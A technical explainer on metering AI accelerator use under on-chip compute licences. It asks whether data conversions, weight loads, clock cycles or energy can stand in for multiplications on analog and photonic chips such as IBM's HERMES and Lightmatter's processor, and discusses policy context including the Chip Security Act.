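# Usage meters for analog and photonic AI chips: counting conversions, weight loads, clock cycles and energy

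## On-chip licences and what a usage meter has to do

An on-chip usage licence is a cryptographically signed message that allows one particular chip a stated amount of use. The chip keeps a tally of its use and, when it reaches the stated amount, stops or slows down until its owner supplies another licence. Researchers in AI governance have proposed such licences for accelerators, which are chips such as Nvidia's H100 that train and run large AI models. Most of an accelerator's work is multiplying large tables of numbers.

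The usage meter is the circuit that keeps the tally. On a digital chip, it can count multiplications because each one goes through an arithmetic unit. Analog and photonic chips compute using physical effects, such as currents adding on a wire or light passing through modulators, and no instruction marks each multiplication. The meter therefore has to count a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the computation.

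### Why put a licence on a chip

Chips can't be copied the way data and algorithms can. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that one party can physically deny a chip to another, and that a few companies, mostly in countries allied with the United States, dominate the supply chain. The US government already uses that leverage through export controls on advanced AI chips. These controls apply at the point of sale, and Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that they provide no way of checking who uses a chip afterwards or detecting whether it was rerouted through a third country.

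A licence would keep controls in force after a chip is sold. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, identified export-control enforcement as an especially promising early use of mechanisms built into chips. A smuggled chip would stop working when its current licence expired. A regulator alarmed by a new AI capability could also withhold further licences, and chips already in data centres would stop. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes this as a pause button. In its scheme, a national regulator or treaty body sets a quota of floating-point operations (FLOPs, the basic arithmetic steps on numbers with fractional parts), and chips halt or slow severely once they have used it.

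The licence has to expire on its own because a stop signal might never arrive. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, notes that nobody can reliably send an "off" message to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

Opponents of on-chip licences have good reasons. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to listen to calls. Worries about privacy and security kept it from wide use. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because it gives leverage to the few states that produce advanced chips, and many importing states will not accept that. Any fixed allowance also becomes less restrictive over time, since better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of computation each year.

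Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, divided an on-chip licensing scheme into three parts in a January 2024 report, and O'Gara and colleagues keep the division. The licence sets how much work the chip may do. The meter records how much it has done. The throttling action stops or slows the chip when the allowance runs out. In RAND's version, as Ansari reports it, the chip falls back to 1% of its performance. Intel already sells a similar commercial product, On Demand, which unlocks certain chip features for customers who buy a licence. Whether a chip multiplies with switching transistors or with light makes little difference to signing a message or halting the chip, but it changes the problem of metering.

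### Petrie's firmware design, step by step

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) described the simplest version he could, which a manufacturer might deliver as an update to firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. Each licence is a small file containing a device ID, a licence ID and a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a digital circuit. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last about eleven and a half days at one billion cycles a second (an illustrative speed, not Petrie's). The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them.

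When the chip starts, it first checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. Then it does the following.

1. It searches its non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, for a valid and unused licence. The device ID must match the chip's own. The licence ID must be higher than any the chip has used before. The allowance must be a reasonable number, for instance not a negative one, and the signature must match the regulator's key.
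2. If no licence passes, the chip returns an error message, requests a licence and performs no computation.
3. If a licence passes, the chip stores its ID as used and adds the allowance to the meter. The owner can then use the chip normally.
4. The meter counts down as clock cycles go by. At zero the chip halts and returns to the first step.

The device ID stops an owner from loading one licence onto thousands of chips. The rising licence ID stops anyone from using the same file twice, and the signature prevents forgery as long as the regulator's private key stays secret. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign, so that one stolen key is not enough to forge a licence. None of these checks stops an owner from saving up licences to use after the regulator stops issuing them, so Petrie would have regulators ask for signed evidence that a chip has used up its old licences before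 they send more.

When the power goes off, the chip keeps its record of which licences it has used but loses its record of how much of the current one is left. Keeping the remainder would take rewritable memory that outsiders cannot write to, which Petrie did not assume the chip would have. An honest owner who restarts a chip two days into an eleven-day licence therefore loses the other nine days.

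Petrie inferred from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100 already has the most important security features, and guessed that a firmware proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. He conceded that, without new hardware, the scheme remains open to physical attack. His 2025 design therefore spreads thousands of small licence-checking circuits across the chip, each with an allowance that falls by one for every authorised operation. Switching from clock cycles to operations matters for analog and photonic cores because the meter then needs a discrete operation to authorise, not just a clock.

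### What a meter could count

O'Gara and colleagues adapt a list of candidate quantities from Kulp's RAND report. The first two columns below follow that list, and the third is an inference from how each quantity arises on a chip.

| Quantity | Work it is meant to reveal | Assumes digital arithmetic units? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of floating-point arithmetic units | High-accuracy matrix multiplication | Yes |
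| Uses of integer arithmetic units | High-speed matrix multiplication | Yes |
| Memory transfer volume | Movement of weights (a model's stored numbers), activations (its intermediate results) and batches of data | No |
| Interconnect transfer volume, over chip-to-chip links such as NVLink | Training or running a model across many chips | No |
| PCIe transfer volume, over the link to the host computer | Saving copies of a model, distributed training, batches of data | No |
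| Joules | How heavily the hardware is in use | No |
| Clock cycles | How heavily the hardware is in use | No |

The only two rows that fail outright on an analog or photonic core are the two that measure arithmetic directly. The RAND report also mentions counting multiply-accumulate operations, or MACs, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running sum. An analog core performs many MACs without issuing any that a counter could detect. If the chip also had digital arithmetic units, a floating-point counter would record only their share of the work.

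The other rows still yield a number, but it may not mean the same thing. A digital accelerator repeatedly fetches weights from memory, so memory traffic rises with work. An analog core that multiplies inside the array that stores the weights can load them once and use them for a long time, so it may do a lot of computation with little memory traffic.

Digital circuitry on such a chip could observe four proxies. Energy and clock cycles are on this list, and weight loading is a narrow kind of memory transfer. The list omits data conversions, where numbers turn into physical signals and back, because a fully digital accelerator does its arithmetic without them.

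### Gaming, tampering and four tests

O'Gara and colleagues leave open which quantities to meter. Their scheme suggests four tests for any candidate: whether it tracks the work, whether an owner can game it, whether an owner can tamper with it, and whether it overcounts honest users' work.

Gaming a meter means using an unaltered chip so that the meter records less work than was done. Petrie's 2025 paper describes one example, "execution bypass", in which an attacker rewrites a workload to run only through parts of the chip that no licence circuit guards. The table above suggests that an owner could also move work to the integer units if the meter monitored only the floating-point units.

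Tampering means altering the meter, its inputs or its stored value. The most obvious example is cutting or overriding the wire that carries the meter's signal. An owner can also tamper without opening the case. Today's accelerators have performance counters that tally memory accesses and arithmetic for debugging, and O'Gara and colleagues note that the user can reset them. Resetting one counts as tampering because it changes a stored value.

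Gaming and physical tampering call for different defences, and they spread differently. A gaming trick is software, so once someone finds it, it can run on every chip of that model at almost no cost. Physical tampering usually has to be repeated on each chip. Petrie gives priority to cheap attacks that work on thousands of chips at once, and Ansari's ranking of attackers fits that view. Ansari expects commercial firms to rely mostly on weak firmware, flaws in licence checking and restructured workloads. Well-funded groups could disturb the chip's voltage to corrupt a licence check or an allowance counter. States could edit circuits with ion beams, though they could hardly do this to thousands of chips one by one.

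The work per count, *w*, connects three of the tests. It is the number of MACs the chip performs for each event the meter records. A regulator who wants to allow *B* MACs has to assume a value, *w*<sub>a</sub>, and issue a licence for *B*/*w*<sub>a</sub> counts. The owner then gets *B* × *w*/*w*<sub>a</sub> MACs. A proxy tracks work well if *w* stays nearly constant whatever the chip is running.

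Suppose the work per count, *w*, can lie anywhere from 1,000 to 10,000 on a hypothetical core, and ordinary users get 2,000. If the regulator assumes 2,000, an owner who rearranges the workload to reach 10,000 gets five times the licensed computation. If the regulator assumes 10,000, nobody can exceed the limit, but ordinary users get only a fifth of the computation their licence was supposed to cover. Both problems come from the gap between typical and maximum work per count, and the regulator's choice of *w*<sub>a</sub> only determines whether some owners can exceed the limit or ordinary users get less than they were licensed for.

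This calculation assumes that nobody has tampered with the count. If an owner can stop the meter or wind it back, no choice of *w*<sub>a</sub> helps. Resistance to tampering depends on where the signal originates, how exposed its path is, and whether a second meter could contradict it. Petrie recommends comparing several readings and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree. That would make tampering riskier, but an honest owner would also lose the allowance whenever a sensor malfunctioned. O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alarms too rare to matter on one chip can still disrupt a cluster of thousands.

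The purpose of the licence determines how strictly to apply the tests. Petrie could accept clock cycles, a loose measure of work, because his design was meant to switch whole chips on or off. A treaty that capped the computation used for a single model would need much closer tracking.

### How far the work has got

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari placed on-chip compute metering on the third step, "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to spread. Petrie's figure of three to six months is much shorter, but it was for a minimal firmware version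 that he knew to be open to physical attack.

Ansari compares three ways of building the meter: Petrie's scattered circuits, a single supervising processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, and the performance counters that chips already have. Ansari judges that adapting the existing counters would cost least but be the weakest option against a determined owner, because the counters were built for debugging and firmware can access them. This is the latest published assessment among these works, though a laboratory may have built a prototype since April.

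Legislation has focused on location rather than usage. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act*, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some means of location verification, but not a usage meter. It would also direct the Commerce Department to study further mechanisms, including "workload verification methods" and ways to modify illicitly acquired chips, so a licensing requirement could conceivably follow.

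Rehman (2026) reports that the House committee's March 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would make the basic mechanisms due after a year instead of 180 days, and that the Commerce Secretary "may", no longer "shall", require the additional ones. The source, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, is a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer that quotes the bill at length.

Location checks are easier to mandate than metering. Ansari puts software-based location checks a step ahead of metering, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays Congressman Bill Foster's account that Nvidia's representatives had told him they could track chips. The same article lists the Chip Security Act among three chip bills that lawmakers were considering for the annual defence bill. On 4 December 2026, Faisal (2026) reported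 in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill. Congress had not yet released the final text.

All of the licensing designs described above assume a digital chip. Petrie's two designs, the RAND list as O'Gara and colleagues adapt it, and Ansari's three kinds of meter make no provision for a core that multiplies with currents or light, though a proposal outside this small group of papers may. O'Gara and colleagues come closest, with a general caution against fitting a mechanism too tightly to the most common chips of the day, since later designs may differ. A meter that counts uses of arithmetic units would be tied to today's chips in this way.

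## How an analog or photonic core carries out one matrix multiplication

A neural network layer multiplies a table of numbers, its weights, by a list of inputs to produce a list of outputs. The table is a matrix and each list is a vector, so the operation is called a matrix-vector multiplication, or MVM. Each output is the sum of the weights in one row, each multiplied by the matching input. If the rows are (2, −1) and (0, 3) and the inputs are 4 and 5, the first output is 2 × 4 − 1 × 5 = 3 and the second is 0 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 15. This takes four multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), one for each weight, including the zero.

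Multiplying a list of 256 inputs by a table with 256 rows and 256 columns takes 65,536 multiply-accumulate operations (MACs). An analog or photonic core does them all in one physical process. The digital circuits around it, where a usage meter would sit, only set the 256 inputs and read the 256 outputs.

### One MVM on IBM's HERMES chip

*A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes the HERMES Project Chip, an IBM research chip that multiplies inside its own memory. Each of its 64 cores stores a 256 by 256 matrix, so the chip holds about 4.2 million weights, far too few for a modern language model.

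The memory consists of phase-change devices, which contain a material whose conductivity depends on how much of it is crystalline. Each weight occupies four devices, two for positive values and two for negative ones. IBM's researchers program the weights before multiplication starts. After that, only inputs and outputs move.

An MVM begins with 256 input numbers of eight bits each. A circuit at the edge of the array turns each number into a voltage pulse that lasts one nanosecond (a billionth of a second) for each unit of the number's size, so an input of 100 switches its line on for 100 nanoseconds.

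Each pulse reaches all 256 memory cells whose weights belong to that input, and each cell multiplies its weight by the input. The current through a cell equals the voltage times the cell's conductance, so the electric charge that flows during the pulse is proportional to the weight times the input. The cells that contribute to one output all connect to the same wire, which accumulates the products by adding the cells' currents.

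Each of the 256 wires ends in an analog-to-digital converter (ADC). In HERMES, each ADC contains an oscillator that runs faster when more current flows and a counter that records the number of oscillator cycles. When the pulses have finished, the count represents the sum of all 256 products. Each ADC outputs two 12-bit numbers, one for the positive current and one for the negative.

A digital processing unit in the core then converts the ADC results to floating-point numbers and corrects for each converter's known errors. It applies the scaling and simple functions the neural network requires, adds a partial result from a neighbouring core if the matrix was too big for one core, and rounds the answer to eight bits. The results leave over digital links at one per clock cycle. In the prototype, data passing from one layer of the network to the next leaves the chip and goes through a programmable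 chip on the test board.

### One phase or four

Weights and inputs can each be positive or negative, so an MVM involves four combinations of signs. In one-phase mode, HERMES handles all four at once by connecting each input line to one of two voltages, depending on the input's sign. In four-phase mode, it handles the combinations one after another and uses the same voltage every time.

The four-phase mode takes about four times as long as the one-phase mode but is more accurate. A phase-change device conducts slightly differently depending on the direction of the current, and in four-phase mode that direction is always the same. Le Gallo and colleagues report a peak of 63.1 trillion operations per second (TOPS) in one-phase mode and 16.1 TOPS in four-phase mode. They ran all their accuracy experiments in four-phase mode, so their accuracy results do not apply to the 63.1 TOPS peak.

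The two modes do the same arithmetic, 65,536 MACs per core for each MVM, so a meter that counted finished MVMs would give the same reading in both. If the meter counted clock cycles instead, its reading would be about four times as high in four-phase mode.

### How long one MVM takes

When all 64 cores multiply at once, they perform 64 × 65,536 = 4,194,304 MACs, or 8,388,608 operations if each MAC counts as a multiplication and an addition. This takes 133 nanoseconds at 63.1 trillion operations per second and 521 nanoseconds at 16.1 trillion.

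Le Gallo and colleagues list 133 and 520 nanoseconds and state that they count a MAC as two operations. Counting it as one would give about 66 nanoseconds for the one-phase mode, which is shorter than the longest pulse. A signed eight-bit number can be as large as 127, so that pulse lasts 127 nanoseconds. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) also gives the chip's latency as 127 nanoseconds.

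The agreement confirms how IBM's researchers count operations, but it is not an independent check of the speed. They obtained the latencies by running the chip's logic design as code and probably calculated the throughput from those latencies.

In a real network, the digital steps take longer than the analog one. Le Gallo and colleagues timed one input passing through a layer of ResNet-9, a small image-recognition network, with the layer spread over eight cores. It took 1,131 nanoseconds in one-phase mode and 1,518 in four-phase mode, of which everything except the MVM took 998 nanoseconds in both cases. Much of that time is queueing, because each core's digital unit processes its 256 results one at a time, which takes 640 nanoseconds even at the unit's top speed of 400 million cycles per second. An analog core in one-phase mode could therefore be idle for most of the time the clock runs,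 even if the next MVM began before the digital work on the last one had ended.

### The same multiplication with light

Photonic cores follow a similar sequence with a few more steps. In the general layout that Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues analyse, a digital-to-analog converter turns each input number into a voltage, which a modulator uses to brighten or dim a beam of light. The beams pass through a circuit in which each element lets through a share of the light that represents one weight. Photodetectors turn the output light into current, amplifiers turn the current into voltage, and analog-to-digital converters read the voltage. Brightness can't be negative, so the circuit produces two outputs and the electronics subtract one from the other.

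*Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a small research chip whose core has nine inputs and three outputs. Each input travels on light of its own wavelength, or colour. Couplers split each beam evenly among the outputs, and a modulator at each crossing passes a fraction of the light set by the weight stored there. All the beams for one output land on the same photodiode, whose current depends on the total light it receives, which is the sum of the nine products. The inputs use separate wavelengths because beams of the same wavelength could interfere with one another and spoil the sum.

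For every input number, the system sends four samples to the modulator: the number, zero, the number with its sign reversed, and zero again. The DACs produce four billion samples a second, so the core can take in one input vector every nanosecond. Each vector requires 27 MACs. The ADCs run at half the DACs' rate, so they take two readings per output in that nanosecond.

Meyer and colleagues measured an average error of about 19% for a single pass through this core and about 11% when they averaged four passes. Averaging repeats the physical work without producing more results, so a meter that counts conversions would record four times as much usage for the more accurate answer.

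### Lightmatter's 2025 processor

In 2025 the American company Lightmatter described a much larger photonic processor. According to its *A New Kind of Computer*, the processor puts six chips in one package and performs 65.5 trillion operations a second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, reports that the processor has four photonic cores, each able to multiply by a 128 by 128 matrix. The other two chips are digital control chips. Lightmatter presents the processor as a research result, and the company's business today is optical links between chips.

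The four cores together perform 4 × 128 × 128 = 65,536 MACs at each step, by chance the same number as a single HERMES core. If Lightmatter counts a MAC as one operation, 65.5 TOPS means a billion steps a second, or one nanosecond per MVM. If it counts a MAC as two, 65.5 TOPS means half a billion steps a second, or two nanoseconds per MVM. Both clock rates are plausible, so they don't show which way Lightmatter counts.

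In the presentation *Silicon Photonics for Artificial Intelligence Acceleration*, Ramey (2020) counted about 8,000 operations per cycle for Mars, an earlier Lightmatter chip whose single 64 by 64 core performs 4,096 MACs per cycle, which is two operations per MAC. If the company kept that convention, two nanoseconds is the better guess. Any licence that sets its allowance in "operations" would need to state how many operations a MAC counts as, or the owner and the regulator could disagree by a factor of two.

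Published accounts disagree about how the 2025 cores multiply. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025), a review of the field, describes them as networks of Mach-Zehnder interferometers, which split a beam in two, delay one half and recombine the halves so that they reinforce or cancel each other. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues write that light only distributes the inputs and that electronics do the weighting and adding. Meyer and colleagues also describe the adding as electronic.

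The electronic version is more credible, although the two papers that support it share three authors. The review also mistakenly lists 65.5 TOPS as an energy efficiency in one place. Mars, the older design, did use interferometers, so the review may be describing that chip instead. If the electronic version is right, the photodetectors in Lightmatter's processor receive the inputs, not finished sums as in Meyer's chip. Circuits behind the photodetectors then scale the currents by the weights and add them, much as HERMES adds currents on a wire.

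Mario Chemnitz, a photonics researcher at the University of Jena who was not involved in the work, pointed out in heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently* that Lightmatter has not fully disclosed its system. A regulator would therefore need Lightmatter's design documents to determine how much computation each meter count represents.

### What the control chips do

More is public about the digital work around the core. *Adaptive Block Floating-Point for Analog Deep Learning Hardware* (Basumallik, Bunandar and colleagues, 2022), written by Lightmatter employees, describes the number format that the company later used in its 2025 processor. An analog signal has a limited range, while the numbers in a neural network can be very large or very small, so the digital circuits rescale them before and after each multiplication. The following example uses a matrix with 1,000 columns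 on a core 128 columns wide.

1. Cut the matrix into eight strips, each at most 128 columns wide, and cut the input vector to match.
2. Divide each row of weights within a strip by the largest value in that row, ignoring signs, so that every number lies between −1 and 1. Do the same with each piece of the input, and keep the divisors as scale factors.
3. Round the numbers to a fixed number of bits, ready for conversion into analog signals.
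4. Let the core multiply, then amplify the output signal and read it with an ADC.
5. Multiply each reading by its two scale factors and divide out the amplification.
6. Add up the partial results from the eight strips.

During inference, a trained model's weights don't change, so the chip needs to scale them only once, but it has to scale the inputs every time.

Amplifying the signal makes up for an ADC that is too coarse. Adding 128 products of eight-bit numbers can give a result about 22 bits long, and the ADC captures only some of those bits. Doubling the signal lets the ADC capture one more bit at the bottom, but it loses one at the top. This usually helps, because the sums in a neural network rarely get large enough to need the top bits.

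Lightmatter also uses control circuits to keep about a million photonic components stable, since small changes in temperature can disrupt them. Ramey describes the digital chip on Mars as storing the weights and inputs, applying the network's non-linear functions, and running everything from a single schedule tied to one clock. If the newer control chips work similarly, they already issue a digital command for every input vector that enters a core, and a meter could count those commands.

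### What extra wavelengths add

Beams of different colours can share one waveguide, the channel that guides light across a chip, without disturbing one another. Designers use this for several purposes, only some of which increase the amount of computation.

The core that Meyer and colleagues built uses different wavelengths to keep the inputs of a single matrix-vector multiplication (MVM) separate. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) describes a 16 by 16 core that uses a pair of wavelengths for each signed number. Neither core performs more than one MVM at a time.

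A photonic core does more MACs in each step when additional input vectors pass through the same weights on additional colours of light. *Parallel convolution processing using an integrated photonic tensor core* (2020) reports a core that handled four input vectors at once this way, with throughput growing in proportion to the number of vectors. Meyer and colleagues project that a 32 by 32 core with four such channels, running at a billion steps a second, would reach 8.2 TOPS (1,024 MACs × 4 channels × 2 operations per MAC × 1 billion steps per second). Lightmatter mentions the technique only as a possible improvement to its processor.

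Each additional parallel vector needs its own modulators at the input and its own readings at the output, so conversions increase with the work. All the vectors use the same weights and the same clock cycles, so weight loads and cycle counts don't increase. On a core with four channels, a cycle counter would show the same reading whether the owner used one channel or all four.

### How far designs vary

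HERMES and Meyer's chip both hold their weights fixed while the inputs change, but some newer designs do not. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) sorts photonic cores into three families. In interferometer meshes, weights change slowly. Weight banks, which often use tiny ring-shaped filters, can in principle take changing weights but generally reuse the same ones many times to offset the overhead of setting them precisely. Time-multiplexed crossbars use fast modulators for both weights and inputs, so both can change at every step. The paper connects the fast designs to attention, the central operation in today's language models, which multiplies two matrices that are both new each time.

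The California company Opticore is building a core with streaming weights. *Large-Scale Photonic Homodyne Tensor Processor* (Hamerly) describes a 256 by 256 photonic processor that receives its weights as a continuous stream of signals and runs at 20 billion samples a second. HERMES can run a whole job without writing any weights, whereas Opticore's core receives weights the whole time it is working. A weight-loading meter calibrated on one design would be useless on the other.

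The output side varies as well. PACE, from the photonics company Lightelligence, has a 64 by 64 array of optical weights and solves optimisation problems by repeating a loop. Its inputs are binary, light or dark. Maurice Steinman of Lightelligence told Dumé that the chip turns each result back into an electrical signal and compares it with a programmable threshold. The one-bit answer goes back in as light for the next round. Liu, Hua and colleagues, who work for Lightelligence under its Chinese name, Xizhi Technology, report in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (2026) that one round takes three nanoseconds. A meter might find no multi-bit ADC readings to count on PACE, but it could count threshold comparisons.

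### What digital circuits can detect

The signals at the edges of a core don't show how many of its MACs were useful. One ResNet-9 layer on HERMES has 2,016 by 224 weights. Le Gallo and colleagues split it into eight pieces of 252 by 224 and padded each with zeros to 256 by 256, so only 86% of the cells in each core held network weights. The core still pulsed and settled as a whole, so a meter that assumed 65,536 MACs per MVM would overcount the useful work by about 16%.

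The events around a multiplication are easier to detect, but what they indicate depends on the design. On HERMES, each MVM opens and closes its own pulse window, so each conversion has a distinct start and end. On the chip from Meyer and colleagues, the ADCs sample continuously, whether or not useful light is arriving, so counting raw samples would be much the same as counting clock cycles. To count work, the meter would need another signal that marks which samples belong to a real input.

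Current is a continuous quantity, so a digital meter needs a sensor and a converter to measure it. IBM's researchers measured the current on HERMES's supply lines from the test board, using voltmeters that averaged over a few seconds. That averaging time is millions of times longer than one MVM, so these readings can show how busy a chip was but can't distinguish individual multiplications.

The table lists the counts for one MVM on a HERMES core and on Meyer and colleagues' photonic core, derived from the published array sizes, clock speeds and sampling rates.

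| Event | HERMES, one 256 by 256 core (65,536 MACs) | Meyer and colleagues' 9 by 3 core (27 MACs) |
|---|---|---|
| Input settings | 256 inputs as timed pulses, in one window or four | 36 DAC samples, four for each input |
| Start and end of conversion | Pulse window opens; 256 ADC results enter registers after it closes | No separate start or end; two ADC readings per output from a continuous stream |
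| Weight writes | None during the MVM | None during the MVM; reloading all the weights takes 62 milliseconds |
| Clock cycles | About 133 (one-phase) or 520 (four-phase) at 1 GHz, then at least 256 in the slower digital unit | Four DAC sample periods, one nanosecond in total |
| Output transfers | 256 eight-bit numbers | Three results, each from two readings |
| Current drawn | Measurable on the supply lines, averaged over many MVMs | Continuous; a projected 2.5 watts for the system, mostly for converters and amplifiers |

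## Counting analog-to-digital and digital-to-analog conversions

An analog or photonic core produces its results as currents, voltages or light, which an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) turns into numbers. In a conventional design, the rest of the chip can't use a result until it has been converted, so every result passes through an ADC. Each conversion ends when a number arrives in a register, and a digital counter can record that event. The count still includes every result when a photonic core uses extra wavelengths of light.

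The amount of computation behind one reading varies about a thousandfold between published designs. A regulator can handle that by looking up the figure for each design. The amount also varies on a single chip depending on what the owner runs, which is harder to handle.

### How many MACs one reading represents

In the simplest case, if a wire adds up *N* products before its ADC reads it, each reading is one finished result and represents *N* MACs.

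Many designs need several ADC readings for each result, because a memory cell can't reliably hold eight bits or the ADC can't resolve the full sum. These designs split each number into slices of a few bits. The core stores the slices of a weight in neighbouring columns and feeds in the slices of an input one after another. An ADC reads every column at every step, and digital circuits combine the readings.

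With one-bit slices, multiplying 3 by 2 (11 by 10 in binary) takes four readings. The core multiplies each bit of one number by each bit of the other, and the readings are 1, 0, 1 and 0. Digital circuits multiply these by 4, 2, 2 and 1, according to the bits' positions, and add the results to get 6. A core without slicing would need one reading.

The work per reading is therefore:

**MACs per reading = products added on the wire ÷ (input steps × columns per weight)**

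*RAELLA* (Andrulis, Emer and Sze, 2023), which presents a design for a chip that computes inside its memory, identifies the same three factors and adds a fourth for how much of the array a model fills. *Benchmarking and modeling of analog and digital SRAM in-memory computing architectures* (Houshmand, Sun and Verhelst, 2023) assumes one reading per column but notes an exception, a chip that uses one ADC for every four columns.

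On IBM's HERMES chip, a reading represents 256 MACs because each wire adds 256 products, the inputs arrive all at once and each weight sits in one cell. This figure depends on what counts as a reading. Le Gallo and colleagues gave positive and negative current separate numbers, so a counter that recorded both would give 128 MACs per count. A counter triggered by input pulses would record four events in the slower four-phase mode, or 64 MACs per count.

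Lightmatter's photonic cores are 128 inputs wide, so each reading represents 128 MACs if each output needs only one reading. A 1,000-column matrix, cut into eight strips, averages 125 MACs per reading.

ISAAC, an influential 2016 design, is at the other end of the range. Its arrays are 128 by 128, according to *Resistive Neural Hardware Accelerators* (2021). *A Low Power In-Memory Multiplication and Accumulation Array with Modified Radix-4 Input* (2021) reports that ISAAC spreads a 16-bit weight over eight cells and feeds in a 16-bit input one bit at a time. Each result combines 128 MACs and takes 8 × 16 = 128 readings, which is one MAC per reading. With 8-bit weights and inputs, a result takes 4 × 8 = 32 readings, which is four MACs per reading.

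RAELLA adds 512 products at a time and usually spreads a weight over three columns. It averages 3.3 analog-to-digital conversions per column for each result, or about 52 MACs per conversion. That is 13 times the figure for eight-bit ISAAC and within the 5- to 15-fold reduction in conversions that RAELLA's designers report.

*Analog or Digital In-memory Computing?* (Sun, Houshmand and Verhelst, 2024) lists the dimensions of several chips that researchers have built. The first and last rows of the table apply the formula to two of them, assuming one reading per column at each input step.

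| Design | Products added | Readings per column for each result | Columns per weight | MACs per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip with 1,024 rows, 2-bit weights | 1,024 | 1 | 2 | 512 |
| HERMES | 256 | 1 | 1 | 256 |
| Lightmatter core | 128 | 1 | 1 | 128 |
| RAELLA, typical layer | 512 | 3.3 | 3 | 52 |
| Meyer and colleagues' photonic core | 9 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 |
| ISAAC, 8-bit | 128 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
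| ISAAC, 16-bit | 128 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| Chip with 16 rows, 8-bit weights | 16 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

A licence for a million readings would thus allow 512 million MACs on one chip and half a million on another. The number of MACs per reading will also keep rising, because ADCs take up much of an analog chip's area and energy, and designers try to perform more MACs with each reading. Andrulis and colleagues cite a design called TIMELY that needs up to 512 times fewer conversions per MAC than ISAAC. A regulator would need a new MACs-per-reading figure for each new design.

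Some ADC readings involve no useful multiplication. When HERMES stores a model, it checks its cells by reading them in diagonal groups of 256, and it may repeat the check up to 30 times. If each of a core's 256 diagonals needed all 30 checks, the ADCs would produce as many readings as they do in 7,680 MVMs, which take about four milliseconds in normal four-phase operation. The overcount therefore matters only to someone who reloads models constantly.

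### Coarse and fine readings

A count of conversions does not distinguish rough readings from precise ones. The HERMES chip can produce either, because its ADC counts the cycles of an oscillator and a longer conversion gives a more precise result.

A regulator could charge for each reading in proportion to its bits, so that a 12-bit reading cost 1.5 times as much as an 8-bit one. In *Modeling Analog-Digital-Converter Energy and Area for Compute-In-Memory Accelerator Design*, Andrulis, Chen and colleagues (2024) modelled four versions of RAELLA. These add together up to 128, 512, 2,048 or 8,192 values before each reading and use ADCs of 6, 7, 8 and 9 bits respectively. The number of values per reading varies 64-fold, and dividing it by the number of bits still leaves a 43-fold difference, so charging by bits does little to correct for the variation.

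The number of bits an ADC needs grows much more slowly than the sum it reads. Sun and colleagues estimate that an ADC needs as many bits as the input has, plus half the base-2 logarithm of the number of products, so adding up four times as many products takes only one more bit. For HERMES, the estimate is 8 + 4 = 12 bits, which is the resolution its ADCs deliver.

A charge that quadrupled with each extra bit would treat the four versions of RAELLA equally, but it would fail badly on a chip with adjustable resolution. An owner who turned the ADCs down from 12 bits to 8 would pay 1/256 as much for the same number of MACs. Even the mild charge, in proportion to bits, would give that owner a one-third discount.

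The number of bits is also a poor guide to the accuracy of the result. In simulations of photonic hardware running a language model, Li, Chen and Mitra (2025), in *Hybrid Photonic-digital Accelerator for Attention Mechanism*, found that replacing 8-bit ADCs with 4-bit ones cut accuracy by more than 20%. More than 85% of the signals fitted within four bits, and the loss came from the rest. RAELLA uses 7-bit ADCs to read sums that could need 17 bits. It arranges the weights so that positive and negative products mostly cancel, which keeps the sums small, and in simulation none of seven networks lost more than 0.14 percentage points of accuracy. Amplifying the signal before conversion, as Lightmatter does, also improves accuracy without changing the number of bits a meter would record.

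Houshmand and colleagues compared chips without adjusting for bits, because they thought adjusting would distort the comparison. In a licence, a flat charge per reading also avoids distortion, because the owner can't reduce the charge by changing the ADC's settings.

### The export-control formula

US export controls also weight computation by precision, but they use the precision of the numbers being multiplied. In the October 2023 version of the Commerce Department's rule, a chip's "total processing performance" is twice its peak number of MACs per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the longer of the two numbers in the multiplication. The rule explicitly covers in-memory processors but gives them no separate formula.

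HERMES would score about 505, which is its 63.1 trillion operations per second (a figure that already counts each MAC twice) multiplied by 8 bits. The threshold for the most tightly controlled chips in that version was 4,800. Neither the ADC's resolution nor analog noise affects the score. Le Gallo and colleagues found that the chip's multiplications were about as accurate as those of a digital chip with three- to four-bit weights, but the formula would still treat them as 8-bit operations.

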